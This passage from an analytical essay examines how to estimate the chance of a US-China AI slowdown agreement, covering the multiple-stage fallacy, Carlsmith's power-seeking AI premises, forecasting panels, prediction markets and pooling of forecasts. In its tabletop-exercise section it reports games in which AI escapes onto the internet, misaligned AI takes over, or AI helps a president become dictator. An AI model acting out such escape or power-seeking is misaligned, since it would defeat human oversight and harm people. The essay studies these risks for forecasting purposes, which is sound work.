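The six steps describe one route to a deal. If there are three independent routes with a 4 percent chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5 percent.

One route to an agreement is the one in *AI 2040*, where an American president makes an offer and China accepts. Another starts with domestic regulation, which Kokotajlo now prefers as a first step. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks Chinese progress builds largely on American progress, so American rules would slow both countries before China had agreed to anything. A third route might begin with smaller measures that he also supports, such as tracking chips or requiring companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers. Governments might later build a treaty on the monitoring they had set up for these measures.

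These routes are not independent either, because they all need political will. Suppose political will is strong in 10 percent of futures, and each route has a 40 percent chance in those futures and none in the rest. Each route still has a 4 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.1 × (1 − 0.6³), or 7.8 percent. A shared cause makes it more likely that all the steps along one route succeed, but it reduces the benefit of having several routes.

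### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to get through, from the crowded early campaign to the party convention, and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each. Trump won the nomination. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver admitting that "we basically got the Republican race wrong". Grindley, in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*, reports that Silver blamed a big mistake and not just bad luck.

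One surprising result can't show that 2 percent was too low, because unlikely things sometimes happen. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the reference website Arbital, makes a better criticism. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance that Trump would pass the last two, while prediction markets put it at 75 percent. Silver had probably estimated the later stages by imagining the Trump he knew in August, whom he expected to lose, when he should have imagined a candidate who had already passed four stages.

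The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attributes the multiple-stage fallacy to three errors. People don't condition the probabilities of later stages on the success of earlier ones, or don't adjust them enough when they try. They overlook routes that skip a stage, such as Trump collecting enough delegates to avoid a convention fight. They also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Yudkowsky considers step-by-step estimation doomed and recommends against using it at all.

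Reluctance to use high probabilities can make the final estimate much too low. If each of the six steps towards a deal really has a 90 percent chance once the earlier steps have happened, the chance of a deal is 53 percent. A forecaster who is uncomfortable going above 80 percent, and so gives each step 80 percent, will get 26 percent. If the same forecaster splits each step in two and gives all twelve parts 80 percent, the estimate falls to 7 percent.

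Besides Silver's forecast, Yudkowsky's main example of the fallacy was blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2016), replied that his probabilities had been conditional and that he knew of only one significant route to revival. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had set the probability at which he would sign up before building his model. He accepted that it is hard to imagine having watched the earlier stages succeed, but still thought that estimating each stage was better than guessing at the whole. He pointed out that businesses regularly estimate in stages when they predict what share of potential customers will get through each step of a sale.

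That comparison supports the arithmetic more than it supports forecasts of a treaty. A business can observe thousands of people at each stage and measure how many continue. There is no comparable record of governments agreeing to verify a slowdown in AI, so a forecaster has to guess the later conditional probabilities.

Estimating the whole event at once can hide steps that need to succeed. For example, a ten-year deal has to survive every one of its ten years, although "it holds" sounds like a single step. If the deal has a 5 percent chance of collapsing in each year it reaches, it has only about a 60 percent chance of lasting the decade. Someone who pictures a fairly stable treaty and says 80 percent is assuming an annual risk of just over 2 percent, perhaps without realising it.

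Multiplication also magnifies overconfidence. If each of six steps has a 60 percent chance and a forecaster says 70, the product is 12 percent instead of 4.7. Forecasters can also overestimate when they combine alternative routes to an outcome. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that giving moderate probabilities to many alternatives can make almost anything look likely. Ten independent routes at 10 percent each give a 65 percent chance that at least one works. According to the post, people seldom do this calculation and more often just say that something could happen in many ways, which leaves the overestimate implicit.

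The chain rule is correct, so Yudkowsky is objecting to the numbers people put into it. Dividing an event into steps tends to make the estimate too low when the steps share a cause or the forecaster avoids high probabilities. It can make the estimate too high when the forecaster leaves out a necessary step or gives the listed ones too high a probability.

### An estimate of 0.4 percent

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is one of the boldest uses of this method in AI forecasting. Ari Allyn-Feuer led work on AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an OpenAI engineer who had done well in several forecasting tournaments. They defined transformative AGI as AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and was already in wide use. They entered the paper in an essay contest run by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.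 The contest's judges had given estimates from about 10 to 45 percent.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems learn faster than humans | 40% |
| AI costs less than $25 an hour to do a person's work | 16% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
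| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based the lowest factor, cost, on a comparison with the human brain. They estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expected hardware to improve no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years. They would have set the probability even lower, but they were very unsure how much computing AI would need compared with a brain.

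They expected readers to object that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. They replied that their steps were general enough to cover many kinds of AI, and that they had adjusted the later probabilities to fit a world close to transformative AGI. For instance, they assumed such a world would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's. They also thought it would face more regulation and a higher risk of war, because countries without the technology would feel threatened.

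The last few rows still have a problem with conditioning. If companies have already mass-produced the robots and the chips by 2043, then no war or depression stopped them, so the earlier steps, taken literally, make some of the later ones almost certain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders seem to condition instead on the world being *on track* to complete the earlier steps. This matters less than one might expect, because the answer is only 1.1 percent even without the last five factors.

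It is harder to say how much the cost and production steps depend on each other. Both depend on how much computing AI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought production would be easy if the world needed about 100,000 silicon wafers for AI chips and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. If AI turns out to be cheap to run, it probably needs fewer chips, which makes the production step much more likely. They said they had allowed for this in their 46 percent, but readers can't easily check whether they allowed enough.

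Since 2023, software has advanced quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete alone has continued to grow exponentially. It may be growing faster, though the best-known test has become too easy to measure it well. This growth and Kokotajlo's even odds on fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 suggest that the first two probabilities, 60 and 40 percent, were too low. But raising both to 100 percent would increase the final answer to only 1.7 percent. Raising the cost step to 100 percent as well would increase it to about 10 percent.

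The main disagreement is about whether automated research could overcome the physical limits. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would rapidly speed up hardware progress, because chips are already close to the limits of energy efficiency. If AI researchers found ways to run the same systems with far less computing, the cost, chip and power steps would all become easier at once. The 2043 deadline is still far off, but an estimate below 1 percent now needs a stronger argument than it did in 2023.

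### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith used a shorter chain to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, roughly meaning that they destroy most of humanity's long-term potential. He estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones held. He gave a 65 percent chance that people will be able to build systems that have advanced abilities, can plan, and understand how power works, and an 80 percent chance that there will be strong incentives to build them. He gave 40 percent to safe versions being much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use, 65 percent to some of these systems doing more than a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, 40 percent to this escalating until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered, and 95 percent to that being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these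 gives about 5 percent.

Carlsmith warned that this estimate was a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate varied from 1 to 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is weak confirmation, as he acknowledged, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

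Other people could use Carlsmith's premises without accepting his numbers. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah chose his own probabilities before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 percent, which he then revised to about 4. The closeness of the two men's estimates is not strong evidence that they are right, since any bias in the way Carlsmith divided the problem would affect both.

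Eli Lifland, who later estimated the outcomes of the plans in *AI 2040*, thought there was such a bias. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that Carlsmith should have asked how the world could reach a state where catastrophe was extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid one. Carlsmith's version treats catastrophe as the outcome that requires several things to happen, whereas Lifland's treats safety that way. Both versions should give the same risk under probability theory, but people who tend to choose middling numbers will probably get a low risk from the first and a high one from the second.

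A forecast of a slowdown has the same problem. The six steps make a deal look like it can fail in six places. A forecaster could instead list the conditions for the AI race to continue: investors keep paying, no accident frightens the public, no president decides to negotiate, neither government restrains its own companies, and the technology keeps improving. If each has an 80 percent chance given the previous ones, the race has only a 33 percent chance of continuing. That doesn't mean a deal has a 67 percent chance, because many other things could end the race. But much of the apparent difficulty of a deal comes from which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps.

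In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. The note announcing this gives a new total but no new numbers for the premises, so readers can't see what changed his mind. Modest increases in the probabilities of the first five premises, to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent, would double the product. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) says that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That statement has no deadline and is not limited to AI systems seeking power, so it is not a direct update of the earlier figure.

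### What experiments show

In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether breaking up a question leads to better answers. They had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Breaking up the question helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. Otherwise it often made the estimates worse.

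The chance of an AI deal is uncertain, but these experiments used quantities that had known answers and could be very large. Someone with no idea how many of something a country uses can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and estimating the parts helps to prevent that. Estimating a probability this way also requires working out how the parts depend on one another. The experiments are a reason to try the method for a slowdown, but not to trust the product of the parts over a careful direct estimate.

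There is better evidence that the way a forecaster divides up an event changes how likely it seems. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory to explain this. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events by how much evidence, or support, comes to mind for each. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s is the amount of support. Naming the parts of an event usually increases its support, because people think of possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked. Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about causes of death. On average, the students put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58 percent. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average answers added up to 73 percent. The car repair diagrams mentioned earlier had a similar effect.

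Experts make this error too. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied political forecasting for two decades, asked experts to estimate the probabilities of many detailed futures for a country, and their estimates added up to well over 100 percent. The experts most open to different ideas, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to it, perhaps because they could imagine more ways for each future to happen. Kaufman noticed the effect in his first cryonics model, which had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure.

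Suppose a forecaster considering a slowdown has one unit of support for a deal and four for failure. The theory predicts an estimate of 20 percent. If listing six ways for talks to fail raises the support for failure to nine, the estimate drops to 10 percent. If instead listing three routes to a deal raises its support to two, the estimate rises to 33 percent. In either case, the forecaster has learned nothing about Washington or Beijing unless the list included something they had missed.

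### Checking the answer

Listing the steps to an agreement affects people's judgement, so a forecaster should write down a direct estimate first. Suppose the direct estimate is 15 percent, but multiplying six steps with conditional probabilities of 60 percent each gives 4.7 percent. To get 15 percent, the steps would need probabilities of about 73 percent each. The forecaster can then imagine reaching each step after all the earlier ones have succeeded and ask whether 73 percent seems reasonable. If 60 percent seems too low for only some steps, the forecaster can reconsider those. If it still seems right for every step, the direct estimate was probably too high, unless it included other routes to a deal.

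It also helps to vary the chance that political will, the shared cause, is strong. This table does that and keeps each step's chance at 90 percent when will is strong and 30 percent when it is weak.

| Chance of strong political will | Average chance per step | Deal, if steps were independent | Deal, with shared will |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 25% | 45% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 50% | 60% | 4.7% | 27% |

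If all six steps depend on the same political will, the chance of a deal is a little more than half the chance of strong will, because a deal is almost impossible without it. The 5 to 20 percent that 80,000 Hours reports for Plan A, or something like it, would correspond to a 9 to 38 percent chance of strong will. A forecaster who accepted this model could spend less time adjusting the six steps and more time looking for evidence of strong political will. However, the chances given to each step, 90 percent with strong will and 30 percent without it, are also guesses. If each step had an 80 percent chance under strong will, a 25 percent chance of strong will would give a 7 percent chance of a deal instead of 13 percent.

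Finally, the forecaster should look for missing routes, preferably with help from someone who thinks a deal is more likely. Two routes that differ only in who proposes the talks are probably one route, and counting them separately would inflate the estimate. Each route also has to meet the original definition of the event, so a slowdown without inspections would not count.

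## What forecasting panels and simulation exercises can show

A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of the steps towards a deal still has to guess each probability. One remedy is to combine estimates from many people, preferably those with a track record on earlier questions. Another is to have players act as presidents, company heads and AI systems and watch what they do. Researchers have used both methods to study relations between the United States and China over AI. Role-playing results are especially easy to misread.

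### The record on political questions

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported a two-decade study of 284 political experts who made roughly 28,000 predictions. They typically predicted whether something such as a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same over a period of one to ten years. On average, their forecasts were little more accurate than giving all three outcomes equal probability, and less accurate than simple rules that extended the recent trend. Outcomes they called impossible happened about 15 percent of the time.

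That last figure is a reason not to rule out a deal altogether, but it isn't the probability of a deal. When a question has three possible answers, each comes true a third of the time on average, whereas a new kind of treaty has a much lower base rate.

Forecasters did better in a tournament that IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, ran from 2011 to 2015. University teams answered about 500 questions on world affairs, most of which closed within a year. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, recruited thousands of volunteers, trained some of them briefly, put some into teams and gave more weight to forecasts from those with better records. Its combined forecasts beat those of a control group by about 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, and IARPA then dropped the other teams. The top 2 percent of the volunteers became the first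 superforecasters, and most of them continued to forecast well.

These results show that some people can forecast politics well a few months ahead. A US-China slowdown could be years away, and there is much less evidence about forecasts that far ahead. The best comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), in which Tetlock and three colleagues revisited forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Experts had estimated which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and which borders would move, over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock's team picked these subjects because they change slowly enough to give forecasters a reasonable chance. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on borders the further ahead the forecasts looked.

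It is unclear whether an AI deal would be more like a nuclear bomb programme or the border changes when the Soviet Union broke up. Specialists can notice a bomb programme years ahead because it needs reactors or centrifuges, and they might get similar notice of a deal from inspection technology for AI. But a deal that came suddenly after an accident would be more like the border changes, and specialists would probably have little advantage in predicting it.

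### Why low probabilities are hard to check

Suppose a panel gives each of 20 proposed agreements a 5 percent chance, and none of them happens. If 5 percent was right, the chance of that result was 36 percent (0.95²⁰). If the true figure was 10 percent, the chance was still 12 percent. Twenty questions are therefore too few to show which figure was more accurate.

With 150 independent questions, a sensible rule would be to reject the panel's 5 percent estimate if 13 or more of the events happened. The rule would wrongly reject an accurate estimate about 4 percent of the time. If the true chance was 10 percent, it would correctly reject the estimate about three times in four. Telling 1 percent from 2 percent with similar reliability takes about 800 questions.

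Agreements between rivals don't provide nearly that many. Vaynman counts about seven arms control agreements a decade, and few of those resemble a slowdown. Writing more questions about AI treaties would not help much, because nearly all the answers would depend on the same relationship between the United States and China. Fifty such questions might provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

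Scoring rules such as the Brier score also do little to reward skill at estimating small probabilities. A forecaster who announces p when the true chance is q receives an average penalty (p − q)² higher than one who announces q. Saying 10 percent when the truth is 5 adds 0.0025, the same as saying 55 when the truth is 50, although the first estimate is double the true chance. A forecaster can therefore win tournaments while being careless about whether a rare event has a 2 or a 6 percent chance.

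In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tried to get around the shortage by writing three scenarios about the AI industry and US-China tensions, then asking a crowd to forecast nearer-term developments that bear on them. A crowd can build a track record on such questions much faster than on the scenarios themselves. But someone still has to decide what each development implies for the scenarios, and the set of scenarios may have gaps. CSET's *Future Indices* explains that the centre left out a fourth scenario, in which tensions ease and the AI industry declines, because experts thought it unlikely. Of the four, that scenario comes closest to a negotiated slowdown.

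### Forecasts of AI agreements

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the LEAP panel's forecasts of when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Such a restriction would be easier to achieve than a deal. The panel, which had 339 experts when Murphy and colleagues described it, made the forecasts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50 percent by 2030.

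Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic. The suspension did not count as the event the panel was forecasting, because Anthropic had already released both models, but many readers would still say that the event had more or less happened. The 50 percent figure is relevant to a US-China deal mainly if the deal begins with domestic rules, and it doesn't measure whether China would follow.

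Metaculus, a website that scores volunteers' forecasts, has asked directly about an AI treaty. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) requires a treaty "that controls or monitors AI development". *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* uses the same description but requires only that the two countries have signed. *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus page of related questions, has the most recent of these figures. A dash means the number isn't available.

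| What has to happen | Date of forecast | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries are party to a treaty | October 2024 | – | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both countries have signed a treaty | January 2025 | 19 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Both countries are party to a treaty | July 2025 | – | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both countries are party to a treaty | August 2025 | 22 | 16% | 25% | – |

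A country can sign a treaty without ever becoming a party to it. The United States signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, and the Senate has never approved it. The figure in the second row should therefore be higher than the others. But the gap is large, and with 19 and 22 forecasters, it may be due as much to who answered as to the wording.

Neither wording requires a slowdown. A treaty that made companies report their largest training runs would probably count, even if they trained as fast as before. If forecasters gave 16 percent to any treaty of this kind by 2030, they should give less to one that also limits the pace and lets each side inspect the other. A slowdown might also happen without a treaty. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security firm Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators and concluded that a US-China treaty won't happen on the current course.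 In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it, but he expects a deadly accident to lead the two presidents to talk directly. If they agreed on an emergency pause, a forecaster who gave the treaty 1 percent would get an excellent score despite missing a major event.

Forecasters consider wider bans less likely. In October 2025, the 48 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021), a question about autonomous weapons, gave the United States a 5 percent chance of signing before 2031.

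Prediction markets let people bet on such questions, which should attract anyone with information the current price doesn't reflect, but few people have bet on AI restraint. According to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?*, traders on the Kalshi exchange put the chance at 10 percent on 3 June 2026. They had traded about $5,000 in all and $4 in the previous day. The rules cover four companies and count a pause in "any AI research training or development for safety reasons", so a two-week halt to one project might count. Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel* shows seven traders and $72 of bets on whether the Trump administration would announce one by 22 May 2026.

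When little money is traded in a prediction market, a wrong price can persist because nobody earns much by correcting it. Prices can also move for no visible reason. The Rio Times' *US-Iran Meeting Odds Fall to 22.5%* describes a market in which the odds of a diplomatic meeting fell from 38.5 to 22.5 percent within a week in November 2026, with no single cause reported. About $7,800 was traded in a day.

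Prediction markets can also overprice unlikely events that are years away. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if there is a treaty by 2030 trades at 7 cents, and a trader is certain there won't be one. She can buy the opposite contract for 93 cents and receive a dollar in four years, a return of less than 2 percent a year. Unless the exchange pays interest, she would do better with an ordinary savings account, so the price stays too high.

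A conditional forecast would help a government more than any of these, particularly a forecast of the chance that China would accept a serious US offer. Such forecasts are even harder to check. In Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty?*, 11 people gave a treaty a 1 percent chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5 percent if it did neither. The condition came true, so Metaculus scored the first forecast and cancelled the second. Forecasts of China's reply to a US offer would also have to be cancelled if the United States never made one.

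Surveys of opinion can be mistaken for forecasts of this kind. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 70 percent of respondents believed that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent by 2035. That figure measures how many experts expect an effect, not how likely they think an accident is or how often one would lead to a deal.

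### The persuasion tournament

Forecasters who disagree might get closer to the truth by arguing. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes them as two groups with different claims to knowledge about the future. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments. The institute rewarded accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

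The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6 percent chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were about 3 and 0.4 percent. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gaps. A later project brought together people who worried about AI and people who didn't, and they ended about as far apart as they began, with a gap of roughly 20 percentage points. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found would close the gap by only about one point on average.

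Some of the difference may come from selection, because people who think extinction is likely are more inclined to study it. But both groups had read the same arguments by the end, so missing information can't explain much of the remaining disagreement. People who start from different views of how governments behave will probably not come to agree about a US-China deal through discussion either.

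The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. These four surprises had much the same cause, so they are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be.

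The experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in the two groups did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

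The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Applied to a US-China slowdown, it would be right in every year without a deal and wrong in the year one was reached. A forecaster can therefore have a good average score and still fail to predict any rare agreements, so it is useful to check how they did on the few occasions when something unusual happened.

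The institute also found that every correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views about long-term risks was close to zero. Nobody can yet use short-term records to decide between the experts' estimate of 6 percent and the superforecasters' estimate of 1 percent. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030.

LEAP's experts may be underestimating AI progress, as the tournament's forecasters did. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* suggests, from recent benchmark results, that the median expert is still underestimating it substantially. If so, panels may also overestimate how much time governments have to negotiate. That could make a deal less likely than the panels think, although faster progress might also alarm governments sooner.

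### Forecasts by AI systems

AI systems now compete with these panels. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in August 2026. A month earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting test. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but he has changed his mind since arguing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

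These results concern ordinary questions that close fairly soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an earlier test where AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they only partly understood them. Specialists in the article expect gradual improvement but think AI systems are still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. It is also uncertain whether AI systems can separate the effects of a deal from the effects of the competent governments likely to sign one.

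AI systems face the same shortage of resolved questions about unlikely agreements as people do, but they make it easy to forecast hundreds of events and update the forecasts every day. The Forecasting Research Institute began doing this for catastrophic risks in September 2026 (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). Models draw on a great deal of what human forecasters have published, so a model's agreement with a panel is not independent confirmation.

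### Combining forecasts that disagree

Crowds have repeatedly beaten single experts at forecasting (Axios, *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*, 2020). In the persuasion tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one, and for low probabilities the result depends a good deal on the pooling method.

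Suppose one forecaster gives a deal 3 percent and another gives it 15. The average of their estimates is 9 percent. The main alternative works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds here are 3/97 and 15/85. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives their geometric mean:

√(3/97 × 15/85) ≈ 0.074

Converting back gives 0.074/1.074, or about 7 percent.

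The simple average is right for a reader who thinks that one of the two forecasters understands the situation but can't tell which. The figures of 3 percent and 15 percent then have an even chance of being correct, which makes the overall probability 9 percent. Simple averages also keep probabilities consistent, because if every forecaster's figures for a set of exclusive outcomes add up to 100 percent, so do the averages.

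The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend when both forecasters are sensible and have weighed much the same evidence differently. It also gives the same result whether the group pools its estimates before or after updating on news. Suppose something happens that is four times as probable if a deal is coming as if it isn't, so each forecaster multiplies their odds by four. Their estimates become 11 and 41 percent, which pool to 23 percent. Updating the original pooled estimate of 7 percent also gives 23 percent. Simple averaging gives 26 percent if the forecasters update first and 28 percent if they pool first.

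One very low estimate can dominate a geometric mean. If the first forecaster said 0.01 percent instead of 3 percent, the pooled figure would fall to 0.4 percent, while the simple average would be 7.5 percent. An estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecaster thinks. A group should therefore be wary of the method if some members say "practically impossible" without considering whether they mean one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. The median, which the institute uses for its panels, avoids this problem in larger groups, but it does not reflect how far the extreme estimates are from the rest.

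Both kinds of average can be wrong when forecasters know different things. Suppose the two forecasters both started at 20 percent. One then studied the Senate and lowered the estimate to 3 percent, while the other studied Beijing and lowered it to 15 percent. If their findings are independent, someone who knew both would multiply the original odds by both reductions and reach about 2 percent, lower than either forecaster. The Good Judgment Project made a similar correction by pushing its combined forecasts further towards 0 or 100 percent. Most people forecasting a deal read the same few sources, so a large correction would be hard to justify there.

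No formula helps if one forecaster counts a joint declaration as a deal and the other requires inspections.

### What happens in tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, players play governments, companies and sometimes AI systems, and respond to events over several turns. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project had run about 100 of them. Most begin a few months before companies automate AI research and cover about a year in six or seven turns. The organisers tell players to do what they think their character would really do. The usual result is a race that ends with superintelligent AI in a position to take over. The person playing the AI largely determines whether it does, because they decide whether its goals match what people intended.

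In three or four games, an AI escaped and spread across the internet, which frightened governments into an agreement. They shut down most of the world's data centres and planned to rebuild slowly and openly, much as in Plan A. But the AI was still at large, moving between collections of laptops, and the United States or China, or both, had a secret project running on smuggled chips. Time then ran out, so nobody knows how these games would have ended. Kokotajlo also describes many cases in which leaders let the situation become very dangerous, then reversed course and cooperated, usually too late.

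In about ten other exercises, the organisers told the players at the start that the United States and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A, and left them to settle the details or back out. These games went much better on average, although several failed. In one, governments limited computing power without requiring companies to publish their research. Too few researchers could work with the AI systems, so safety research made little progress. A few years later a new American administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened roughly twice. In another game, researchers solved the safety problem, but the American president used the obedient AI to become dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

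These counts depend on how the games were designed, so they can't be read as the odds of a real shutdown. Four shutdowns in about 90 games is a little over 4 percent, just below the 5 to 20 percent that *AI 2040* gives for Plan A or something like it. But the organisers chose to start most games just before research was automated, when there was little time left to negotiate. Starting every game with a handshake between the two presidents would have produced far more agreements without changing the real chance of one. The organisers also invited the players, wrote the rules and judged what each move achieved. People who volunteer for a game about AI risk may be quicker than real politicians to see the danger, or more inclined to act out the disaster they expect.

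The counts are also rough, because Kokotajlo gave them from memory. Even if the games were a random sample of possible futures, 4 in 90 would be compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 11 percent.

The games can show how an agreement might come about or fail. Anyone estimating the probability of a deal step by step should now include a route in which an escaped AI forces governments to act, and ask whether they could act in time. The failed Plan A games suggest that a limit on computing power needs some way to keep safety research going, and that a change of president is a dangerous moment. Planners can examine these hypotheses by other means, and they are useful even if the games exaggerate how often such things happen.

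Exercises with real officials address one of the doubts about the players. RAND, an American research organisation, simulates a meeting of the president's senior security advisers after a crisis caused by AI, and has reported on four runs of one scenario. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, in each of which fifteen to twenty senior German, Dutch or French officials played cabinet members. These exercises can show what officials misunderstand or lack the power to do. But the players in each exercise all belong to one government, so the exercises can't show whether a rival would accept that government's offer.

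Some research suggests that role-playing can help predict decisions. In an experiment published in 2002, the New Zealand researcher Kesten Green used six real conflicts. People who acted out the parties' roles reached the same decision as the real parties 64 percent of the time. Game theory specialists predicted the decision correctly 37 percent of the time, and people who only read the descriptions did so 28 percent of the time. Using ordinary people as players instead of political elites may also matter less than it seems. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the general public, and found that researchers tend to exaggerate how differently the two groups decide.

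Green's participants, however, chose from a short list of decisions, and the conflicts involved familiar things such as pay and company takeovers. Players in an AI game have to invent the technology and the institutions, and nobody can yet check their choices against real events. Organisers could learn more by changing one condition at a time. If players reached a stable deal in 12 of 20 games with research transparency and 4 of 20 without it, neither figure could be used as a probability, but the difference would be informative because the same players, rules and referees would have affected both sets of games.

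## Revising the estimate as events arrive

A forecaster with a starting estimate has to decide how far to revise it as news arrives. Probability theory gives a rule for this, and the right revision is often smaller than the headlines suggest. In 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on AI, and President Trump said he would not put on the brakes. A forecaster who raised the estimate a little after each hopeful headline and lowered it after each setback might move it too far.

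### Odds and likelihood ratios

The rule is simplest with odds. A 10 percent chance of a deal is odds of 1 to 9. When evidence arrives, the forecaster multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a deal is coming than if it isn't. If D stands for a deal and E for the evidence:

P(D | E) / P(not D | E) = P(D) / P(not D) × P(E | D) / P(E | not D)

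This follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(D | E) equals P(E | D) × P(D) / P(E), and P(not D | E) equals P(E | not D) × P(not D) / P(E). Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E).

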